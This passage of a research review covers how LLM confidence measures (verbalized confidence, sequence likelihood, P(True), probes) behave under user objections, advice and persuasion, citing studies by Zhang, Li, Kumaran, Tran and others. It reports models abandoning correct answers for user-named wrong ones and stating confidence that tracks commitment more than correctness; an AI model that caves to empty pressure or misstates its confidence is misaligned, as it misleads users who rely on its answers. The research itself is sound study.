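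Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the BCC separately for each round. In the A-or-B game, the prompt gives the probabilities for both types of opponent, so they could calculate the expected update exactly. In the other two games, they estimated it from a model's own probabilities for each move or clue.

In the early rounds, the internal estimates updated much more closely to Bayes' rule than the model's reports did. Both became less coherent as play continued. The BCC of the internal estimates fell below half of its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by turn 3 of the other two. For Llama 3.1 70B in the A-or-B game, the slope was about 1 at first, meaning the updates were the right size, and later dropped below 1. The later updates still tended to go in the right direction but were too small. All the hidden facts in this part have a fixed set of answers, so the comparison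 is between probes and token probabilities and doesn't show how stated numbers drift.

Every A should add the same 0.81 to the log-odds in the example with two types, so smaller log-odds changes in later rounds are an error. Smaller changes in percentage points would be normal, because the probability approaches 100%. One possible cause of the error is that the activations represent the opponent's average behaviour instead of the accumulated evidence. If the opponent plays B and then A, the share of As rises from 0% to 50%. If an A in round 10 follows five As in nine rounds, the share rises only from 56% to 60%. An estimate based on the average would react less and less to each move, even though each move is equally informative.

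Llama's activations also did not retain all moves equally well. In round 15, a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those from the middle rounds. The order of moves in this game carries no information about the opponent's type, so an ideal estimate would weight them all equally.

The prompts restricted the models to replying with only their move, so they could not write out any reasoning. Since reasoning made such a difference in ProteinWorld, a model that reviews the whole record before each answer may not show the same drift.

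The models often did not act on their internal estimates, even when those estimates were accurate. In about 95% of the A-or-B games, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, choosing replies this way would have earned 96.2% of the gain available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy exactly.

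## Persuasion without evidence

An opponent's move or a hint about a city contains some information. A user's reply of "That doesn't sound right to me" may contain none. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested how the usual confidence measures cope with such replies. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the guessing games.)

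### A question, an answer and an objection

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions (NQ). After each answer, they sent one of eight objections, chosen at random, and recorded the model's second answer. The objections include just the question "Are you certain about that?", an appeal to what most people think, and a claim that the answer is stupid. Only one of the eight includes a different answer. This may matter because Tran found that P(True) responds mainly to contradiction that includes a specific wrong answer.

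The researchers sent the objections whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the objections contain no evidence. The models couldn't know this, and real users probably object more often to wrong answers, so it would be reasonable for the models to lose some confidence, but not to switch from a right answer to a wrong one and remain just as confident. The prompt also limited every answer to four words, so the models had no room to explain or check anything.

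To measure calibration at each stage, the researchers use ECE@T, which is ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn T:

ECE@T = Σ (n(k) / N) × |accuracy(k) − mean confidence(k)|

Here N is the number of answers at turn T, n(k) is the number in confidence group k, and the sum runs over the groups. Like InfoECE, ECE@T treats each stage of a dialogue separately, but it compares averages within each confidence group instead of across the whole stage, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

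### Calibration before and after the objection

The table shows ECE@1 → ECE@2 for the four untrained measures, in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Sequence likelihood | Verbalized confidence | P(True) | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 6.4 → 26.4 | 22.0 → 41.7 | 22.9 → 32.5 | 19.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama, SciQ | 7.3 → 21.6 | 15.1 → 32.1 | 18.2 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 30.1 |
| Llama, NQ | 24.1 → 35.0 | 41.7 → 51.1 | 32.8 → 43.5 | 20.9 → 21.8 |
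| Qwen, TriviaQA | 24.1 → 33.4 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 31.4 → 38.3 | 15.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 12.1 → 24.2 | 20.2 → 35.5 | 17.9 → 22.0 | 21.4 → 24.2 |
| Qwen, NQ | 34.1 → 49.5 | 33.9 → 45.8 | 40.5 → 56.3 | 25.0 → 28.4 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 10.2 → 15.5 | 26.4 → 30.9 | 25.7 → 27.4 | 30.7 → 36.2 |
| Gemma, SciQ | 15.0 → 21.1 | 15.0 → 19.8 | 14.7 → 19.4 | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Gemma, NQ | 22.4 → 26.2 | 48.1 → 47.4 | 44.4 → 43.6 | 20.4 → 21.7 |
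| Mean (arithmetic) | 17.3 → 28.1 | 29.5 → 40.3 | 27.6 → 33.9 | 25.6 → 29.3 |

Calibration got worse in 33 of the 36 comparisons. For Llama on TriviaQA, sequence likelihood had the lowest error before the objection and the largest increase after it, though only barely (19.98 points, against 19.76 for verbalized confidence). This could suggest that the measure that starts out best calibrated worsens the most after an objection.

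The other results don't support that idea. The measure with the lowest first-turn error was the one whose error grew the most in only one of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In eight of the nine, the measure with the lowest error before the objection also had the lowest error after it. Single-turn calibration therefore predicts fairly well which measure will do best under this kind of pressure, though it poorly predicts how large that measure's error will be.

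Averaged over all nine combinations, error rose by almost 11 points for sequence likelihood and verbalized confidence, 6 for P(True) and 4 for self-consistency. Self-consistency's error may have risen least because the experimenter draws new samples after the objection. If the objection makes the model's answers less stable, the samples disagree more and the score falls along with accuracy. But self-consistency started with a large error, and sequence likelihood still had the lowest average error after the objection.

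The increase varied as much across models as across measures. Averaged over the four measures, it was about 10 points for both Llama and Qwen but only about 3 for Gemma.

### Where the extra error comes from

Calibration error can grow even if confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in each of 100 answers, and 70 are correct. After an objection, it replaces 20 correct answers with wrong ones, and its confidence stays at 0.7. Accuracy falls to 0.5, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. The table therefore shows that confidence didn't fall in line with accuracy. It doesn't show that the objections made the models more confident.

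For sequence likelihood, a separate comparison shows how much of the error comes from the conversation itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues also calculated the likelihood of the second-turn answers as if they directly followed the original question, with the first answer and the objection removed. The researchers don't name the dataset for this comparison, but other figures in it match the TriviaQA results:

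| ECE of sequence likelihood | First answer | Second answer, scored in the conversation | Second answer, scored after the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 10.3 |

Nearly all of the extra error disappears when the scoring prompt leaves out the conversation. So the token probabilities still contain a usable estimate for the new answer, but the pressure in the prompt distorts it. A developer with access to token probabilities could apply this fix without any training. However, leaving out the conversation also leaves out any real evidence in it, so the fix would be useless in a guessing game where the user's clues are the only evidence.

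The researchers also compared changes in Llama's confidence with changes in its answers. In 23.7% of the conversations where sequence likelihood rose, the model had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. A program that accepted a revised answer whenever its likelihood was higher than before would therefore make many mistakes. One would also need the share of such switches when likelihood fell to know whether a rise is itself a warning sign.

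### A calibrator trained on arguments

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a correction called MTCal, a two-layer probe that leaves the language model unchanged. It takes as input the model's last hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its next token, and outputs a confidence score for the current answer.

An obvious training target would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers instead group the answers at each turn by their sequence likelihood and use the accuracy of the group as the target. If 55% of the second-turn answers with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, the target for each of them is 0.55. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the target and the probe's score:

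loss = average of (group accuracy at this turn − confidence)²

Each dataset provided 800 questions for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

| Mean over three models and three datasets (arithmetic) | ECE@1 | ECE@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 16.1 | 22.6 |
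| Probe trained on all turns together | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| MTCal | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Platt scaling fits a simple curve that converts one score into another. It also uses labelled answers, but it treats a high likelihood the same way whether the answer was the model's first or one it gave under pressure. The method in the third row uses the same kind of probe as MTCal, but with targets that don't depend on the turn. Giving each turn its own target reduced the second-turn error from 15.2 to 4.5 points.

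MTCal improves the level of the confidence scores more clearly than their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE@T doesn't measure that ability. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), depends on both. With Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score (multiplied by 100) fell from 22.2 for sequence likelihood to 20.0 for MTCal, a much smaller improvement than the one in ECE. With Gemma on SciQ, plain verbalized confidence scored better than MTCal (10.7 against 12.2). The paper does not report AUROC.

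In one example, Llama correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's score rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model keeps this answer through two empty objections. When the model then switches to Henry of Grosmont, the score drops to 0.44. An answer that the model keeps under pressure may be more likely to be correct than one it abandons, much as agreement between samples is a sign of correctness. The model's behaviour can therefore justify the rise, even though the user has provided no evidence about English history.

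That justification depends on the training conversations resembling the real ones. Training requires the correct answer to every question and a label for every reply under pressure. A probe trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on SciQ and NQ, which shows that MTCal transfers to new questions. But the objections came from the same set of eight, so the result does not show whether MTCal also transfers to new kinds of pressure, such as a long false argument or an invented expert.

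The training data also contain objections to both right and wrong answers. If users mostly object to wrong answers, the answers that the model defends will be correct less often than in the training data, and MTCal will score them too high. Developers would have to notice each change in the kind of pressure, then collect and label new dialogues for it. MTCal also requires access to hidden states, which providers of closed models don't offer.

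### When a model sees its own earlier answer

A model's earlier answer normally stays in the conversation, so the model sees that answer along with any objection to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the earlier answer from the effect of disagreement. They could hide the model's first answer from it because a language model has no memory outside its prompt.

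The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt showed either that answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice from another language model. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. The model then gave a final answer.

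The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities. They read the logits for "a" and "b" just before the model chose between them, and converted these to probabilities with the softmax function. Using separate questions, they picked the softmax temperature that best calibrated the scores, which was 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, their main model, 2.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.5 for GPT-4o. A temperature of 3.3 turns a raw probability of 99% into 80%, so the uncorrected scores were far too extreme. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, did not provide logits, so for that model they could only count changed answers.

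They measured confidence in the first answer even if the model switched to the other. This avoids the problem in Kim and colleagues' experiments and in ECE@T, where a change in confidence may come from a change of answer.

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average. When the model could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it. Across all the advice conditions, it changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when hidden. The visible answer contains no new information about the city, so an ideal confidence score would not have changed.

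Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

- The model might simply copy the visible answer. In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5% of the time, compared with an 8.8% rate of change for its own correct answers. It therefore does more than copy, although it kept the planted error in about a quarter of cases.
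- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the model. With invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, the model still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).
- The effect might depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the effect vanished, with 33.2% of visible answers changed and 31.3% of hidden ones.

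*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar effect in other confidence measures. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for labels such as "high" and "very low".

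The effect varied widely between models. For the stated percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The researchers recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which improved calibration. However, their test scores all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong and almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration.

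This ownership effect may also explain some of the calibration errors after persuasion. Once a model adopts a wrong answer under pressure, the answer appears in the conversation as the model's own, which could raise the model's P(True) and verbalized confidence in it.

### Opposing advice compared with Bayes' rule

Because the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far the advice should move the model. If its confidence in the first answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, Bayes' rule gives:

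new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

For example, a model with 80% confidence should drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, and rise to 90% when the adviser agrees. In both cases it should keep its answer.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, but to supporting advice only 1.10 times as strongly. If the 2.58 ratio applied to the example, confidence would fall by 43 points, to 37%, instead of by 17 points, and the model would switch to the other option.

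Here are the results for the three models with usable logits. The gaps show by how much the model's confidence in its first answer exceeded the Bayesian value, and each arrow goes from a hidden answer to a visible one:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with no advice | 0.00 → +0.21 | −0.08 → +0.14 | −0.15 → +0.14 |
| Gap with supporting advice | +0.05 → +0.09 | +0.03 → +0.07 | −0.02 → +0.05 |
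| Gap with opposing advice | −0.30 → +0.09 | −0.34 → +0.01 | −0.31 → −0.25 |
| Answers changed after opposing advice | 85.0% → 39.2% | 73.8% → 39.2% | 87.9% → 83.8% |
| Reaction to opposing advice, relative to Bayes (answer hidden) | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Reaction to supporting advice, relative to Bayes (answer hidden) | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |

The ratios are less reliable than the gaps because the researchers calculated a ratio for each question, which gives great weight to questions where Bayes' rule requires almost no change. If a model starts at 99% and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the correct drop is only half a percentage point, so a drop of 5 points gives a ratio of about 10. If the adviser's accuracy is 50%, the correct change is zero and the ratio is undefined.

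GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points below the Bayesian value when the prompt contained neither its answer nor any advice, so about half of the 31-point gap with opposing advice may come from the second prompt itself. Gemma 3 12B had no gap in that condition, so its results are the clearest evidence that the model overreacts to disagreement.

The strongest evidence about empty pressure comes from advice with a stated accuracy of 50%. In a choice between two options, such an adviser is no better than a coin and should have no effect. More generally, under Bayes' rule a model should switch only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B with its answer hidden, the researchers found the confidence level below which it switched more than half the time:

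| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Switching point under Bayes' rule (arithmetic) | Observed switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

So the model tended to abandon an answer held with, say, 70% confidence because an adviser no better than chance disagreed. It still changed more of its answers when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher.

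### Why one model can look both stubborn and easily swayed

GPT-4o shows most clearly both the tendency to keep its first answer and the tendency to give way when contradicted. When it could see its first answer and was asked to choose again, it changed only 0.7% of its answers if it received no advice, but 83.8% if the adviser disagreed.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to two separate effects. The model's own visible answer raises its confidence in that answer, and disagreement lowers it by too much. In the Gemma models, the two effects roughly cancelled when the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed. Gemma 3 27B's average gap in that condition was only 0.01 because two large errors offset each other, not because the model updated well. In GPT-4o, the effect of disagreement was much larger.

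The researchers argue that this is more than sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says. A sycophantic model would overreact to both agreement and disagreement, but these models reacted to agreement almost correctly. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

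The pattern appears in some other models but not all. With opposing advice, o1-preview changed 81.8% of its hidden answers and 36.2% of its visible ones, much like Gemma 3 12B. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), so it wasn't following the advice. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and choosing between two latitudes is much simpler than defending an answer in a real argument.

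The experiment also provides no evidence about stated confidence, which may be more closely tied to stubbornness than token probabilities are. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and stated its confidence, then later decided whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". For four models without step-by-step reasoning, confidence stated as one of ten classes predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Calibrated token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65).

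If the same holds in an argument, high stated confidence would show that a model is likely to keep its answer but would be only weak evidence that the answer is right. Kumaran's experiment included no objections from users, so it doesn't test this directly.

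## Four measures on the same conversation

A user who writes "No, it's Lima" both contradicts the model and names another answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not separate these two, so their results can't show which one changes the model's answer or its confidence. Tran varies them separately and scores verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a probe on the same transcripts.

### What the user does and what the user names

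The user can ask again, agree, or say that the answer is wrong, and Tran calls this action the speech act. The message may also contain a payload, which is either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one that Tran calls a foil.

The main experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 questions from TriviaQA, of which it got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation in several versions that differed only in the user's second message:

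| User's second message | Errors repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 | 0.570 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 | 0.565 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 | 0.300 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names the correct one | 65 | 15 | 0.845 |
| Only names the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 0.830 |
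| Says the answer is wrong, names a foil | 0 | 30 | 0.445 |
| Only names a foil | 1 | 77 | 0.215 |

(The totals of 81 and 119 follow by arithmetic from the published accuracies.)

Asking again repaired no errors, while stating the correct answer repaired 65. The request to answer again told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which made repairs less likely, but a plain "Again, briefly" still repaired only 4. Naming the correct answer without contradicting the model repaired 57, so naming the answer accounts for most of the repairs.

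Tran writes that answers "almost never change under the speech act alone". This is true when the user asks again or agrees, but the model lost 71 of its 119 right answers when the user contradicted it without naming another answer. Contradiction alone rarely leads to a better answer.

Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. It corrected 70% of its errors when the user simply named the correct answer, and abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user simply named a foil. The corrections therefore show that the model tends to adopt whatever answer the user names, not that it recognises the correct one. Phi-4, another open model, was more selective. It corrected 50 errors when the user contradicted it and named the correct answer, and abandoned only 8 right answers when the user named a foil instead.

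The effect of naming an answer doesn't depend on the exact wording. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages without an answer repaired errors on 2.6% of all questions on average, compared with 27.5% for messages with the correct answer. In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran kept, stating the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

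### How the four measures changed

The probe is a linear classifier that Tran trained to predict whether the model's first answer was correct. Its input is the average of the model's last-layer activations over the answer tokens. Tran froze the probe after the first turn, so any later change in its score comes from changes in the activations.

All four measures score the model's current answer. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B from the first turn to the second:

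| User's second message | Accuracy (arithmetic) | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.025 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.007 | +0.15 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.030 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.002 | +0.15 |
| Contradicts and names a foil | −0.150 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.258 | −0.03 |
| Contradicts and names the correct answer | +0.250 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.003 | +0.17 |

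The last row shows the clearest failure of verbalized confidence. Accuracy rose to 0.845 after the correction, but stated confidence fell by 0.15, so a user relying on it would have trusted the answers less just as they became much more reliable.

Sequence likelihood rose when the user only asked again, although accuracy fell slightly. Tran argues that this happens because sequence likelihood measures how fluently the model repeats itself. Once an answer appears in the conversation, the same words become easier to predict, whether or not the answer is correct.

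The averages for P(True) obscure large differences between groups of answers, including changes in opposite directions. After the foil, P(True) fell by 0.26 overall, by 0.17 where the answer was wrong both times, and by 0.85 where the model had given up a right answer. The 30 answers in that last group account for about half of the overall fall. After the correction, P(True) rose by 0.15 on the repaired answers, but falls on other answers cancelled out this rise.

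Tran concludes that P(True) responds to contradiction, but the results also support a more favourable reading. When the model replaces a right answer with a foil, the new answer is wrong, so P(True) should fall sharply. The model can therefore output a foil while giving it a low probability of being true, which would make P(True) useful for checking revised answers. However, P(True) rose too little on repaired answers, since a calibrated score would have risen by 0.25 on average after the correction.

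### Which answers the scores rank highest

Tran also compared the scores with correctness before and after the user named a foil, using the 195 questions for which the model gave a readable confidence number at both turns. Tran scored each question with a probe trained on other questions.

| Measure | ECE, first → second turn | AUROC, first → second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.497 → 0.375 | 0.564 → 0.729 |
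| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 → 0.411 | 0.852 → 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 → 0.203 | 0.852 → 0.862 |
| Probe | 0.118 → 0.260 | 0.848 → 0.649 |

Before persuasion, verbalized confidence was barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while the other three measures did better and were equally good. After persuasion, verbalized confidence ranked second, behind P(True). With 195 answers, the sampling error of each AUROC is about 0.03 to 0.04, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only one turn could easily recommend the wrong measure for the other turn.

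The ECE of verbalized confidence improved, but the model was still far too unsure, and the gap between its mean stated confidence and its accuracy grew slightly. Mean stated confidence was 0.28 at first, when accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 after the foil, when accuracy was 0.44, so the gap went from 0.31 to 0.34.

A simpler case shows how ECE can fall anyway. If a model states 0% confidence in every answer, its ECE equals its accuracy, so a drop in accuracy from 0.59 to 0.44 lowers its ECE by 0.15. The score improves only because the model is wrong more often, which brings its accuracy closer to a stated confidence that was too low.

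This may also explain why Zhang, Li and colleagues found that objections raised the ECE of verbalized confidence for the same model and dataset. A loss of accuracy makes calibration worse if the stated confidence starts too high, but can improve it if the confidence starts too low. Tran's mean of 0.28 is unusually low for Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence was much higher in the city-guessing game even though it was right far less often.

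### How far the pattern extends

Tran's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its results are exploratory. Before generating any data, Tran registered the hypothesis that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's estimate would not. Verbalized confidence fell by 0.17 instead. Tran also predicted that the probe would be better than verbalized confidence at predicting correctness after persuasion. Its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and in the table above the probe does worse (0.65 against 0.73). The idea that the measures respond to different parts of a message came after these results.

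The pattern of rises and falls is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Its verbalized confidence fell after all four main messages on all six sets of questions. No other model family with usable numbers showed this, and Phi-4's verbalized confidence rose after all four messages. Tran later checked the other measures on four more models. Asking again raised sequence likelihood on all except Mistral-7B and changed P(True) by no more than 0.03, but the probe's average score fell on three of the four.

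The consistent result across models is that the measures disagree with each other. This is a weaker finding than a stable pattern, since two measures can disagree just because one is noisy or already near its maximum. But it is enough to show that good calibration in one measure is little evidence of good calibration in another.

The probe needs particular caution because Tran's first figures came from the questions used to train it. In those figures, its score on answers that stayed wrong rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, which suggested that the score followed whatever answer the model kept. But a probe scores its own training errors near 0, so almost any change in the activations raises those scores. On new questions, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B after the user asked again, but the rise did not hold up on the other four models.

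### What repairs a persistent error

Tran then used a third turn to try to correct the errors that remained after one request to answer again. Two preregistered studies extended this test to more questions and models, and the second added retrieved evidence. Tran used the BM25 search method to rank sentences from the documents that accompany each TriviaQA question, and put one of them into the user's message.

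| Model (persistent errors) | Asked again | Fresh chat | Correct answer stated | Best sentence with the answer | Best sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (81) | 1% | 0% | 78% | 67% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B (160) | 1% | 0% | 89% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B (139) | 1% | 0% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (61) | 0% | 0% | 92% | 69% | 11% |

The figures for Mistral-7B are too high because the automatic scoring accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, even one that rejected it. When a language model scored the replies instead, the repair rate for a stated answer fell from 72% to 55%, and the rate for a sentence with the answer fell from 76% to 63%.

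The top-ranked sentence corrected only 22% to 27% of the errors, mainly because it usually lacked the answer. The models recovered in 90 of the 111 cases where it contained the answer, but in only 20 of the 330 where it didn't. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

These results don't show whether the sentences worked because they supported the answer or only because they mentioned it. Testing a sentence that mentions the correct answer in an unrelated context would help distinguish these explanations. The foil results suggest that a mention is often enough.

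Tran proposes checking whether retrieved evidence contains the correct answer before using it to correct a model, but a real system doesn't know the correct answer. When the check looked for the model's own answer instead, it repaired only 2% to 12% of errors. The retrieval results cover only the models' answers, because Tran didn't report how the retrieved sentences changed the four confidence measures.

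Tran also let Qwen2.5-7B reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of its persistent errors and on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice. Abstaining worked as a filter, although Tran counts it as a failure because it corrected no errors. The model withheld three quarters of all answers. If the remaining right answers stayed right, about 43 right and 5 wrong answers were left, an accuracy of 90% compared with 58% before.

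### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may behave oddly because it reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran argues for this view, citing the previous section's finding that stated confidence is better at predicting whether a model will later give or withhold an answer than whether the answer is correct.

The model rates its confidence before any mention of abstaining, and the later prompt for the decision doesn't include the rating, so the model can't base its decision on the number it stated. The standard version of that later prompt warned that some questions had no correct option, but the pattern remained when Kumaran removed the warning.

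In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC. But token probabilities did not keep their advantage in predicting correctness. Stated confidence predicted it better in four of the seven combinations with both measures. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

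A measure can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts the truth simply because the decisions are based on it. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6. Its confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1, even if it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75. This would happen even if confidence were only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

To rule this out, Kumaran used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that calibrated token probabilities could predict. For the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

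That argument fails if the same noise affects the decision. A model that wrongly rates an answer at 95% will tend to state 95% and commit to the answer. The remaining part of its confidence would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though the 95% was a mistaken estimate. Kumaran answers that in several cases the remaining part was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones, which random noise wouldn't produce. But the average AUROC over the eight cases was 0.47, too close to chance to establish a reversal.

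The comparison also mixes a difference in the type of measure with a difference in timing. Kumaran reads the token probabilities while the model chooses its answer, whereas the stated confidence and the decision both come after the model has been shown that answer. P(True) would help separate the two differences, because it is a token-probability measure taken after the model is shown its answer, but Kumaran didn't test it. In Tran's experiment, P(True) was the only measure that ranked answers well at both turns.

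### Evidence from the models' activations

Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. So most of the information about the decision to abstain appears once the model has its answer.

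*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for stated confidence. Models form an internal representation of their confidence while they write the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. This representation also contains information that the token probabilities lack.

Kumaran then tested whether changing the model's activations changes its decision. The technique, called steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Kumaran used a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing its overlap with the direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

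An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger steering effect. Models answered multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Gemma 3 27B abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme of steering, and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

This is weaker evidence about confidence than the size of the effect suggests. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction by contrasting questions with a large and a small gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstain option. The direction therefore already included the tendency to abstain, so steering along it would be expected to change abstention. They also derived it from token probabilities rather than stated numbers, so the later Gemma 4 experiment is more relevant to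 stated confidence.

The March study supports the idea that stated confidence has its own link to the decision to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones.

GPT-4o's decision to answer or abstain was a poor guide to correctness. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. For every 100 questions, abstaining removed about 23 wrong answers but also about 34 right ones. A confidence score that predicts this decision well may therefore still be a poor predictor of correctness.

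Researchers disagree about how well models' decisions match their confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models' decisions are approximately rational given their own estimates of success. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty is severe. This doesn't directly contradict Kumaran, because stated confidence could predict which answers a model withholds even if the model doesn't withhold more of them when the penalty rises. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) finds that models often bet in the opposite direction to their stated confidence, which is harder to reconcile with the commitment account.

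### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the mismatch inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy on a question by sampling 50 answers. They then trained two linear probes on the model's activations, one to predict this accuracy and the other to predict the confidence the model stated when told not to solve the problem.

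Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains usable information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

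Two quantities can be related even if their directions are at right angles. The height and weight axes on a chart are at right angles, but taller people still tend to weigh more. The researchers therefore also compared larger groups of directions and found a small overlap. The strongest correlation between the two groups was 0.40, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power after they removed all ten accuracy directions.

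Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning makes stated confidence worse, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". They compared the model's average activations for high and low accuracy to get one direction, and for high and low stated confidence to get another. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution.

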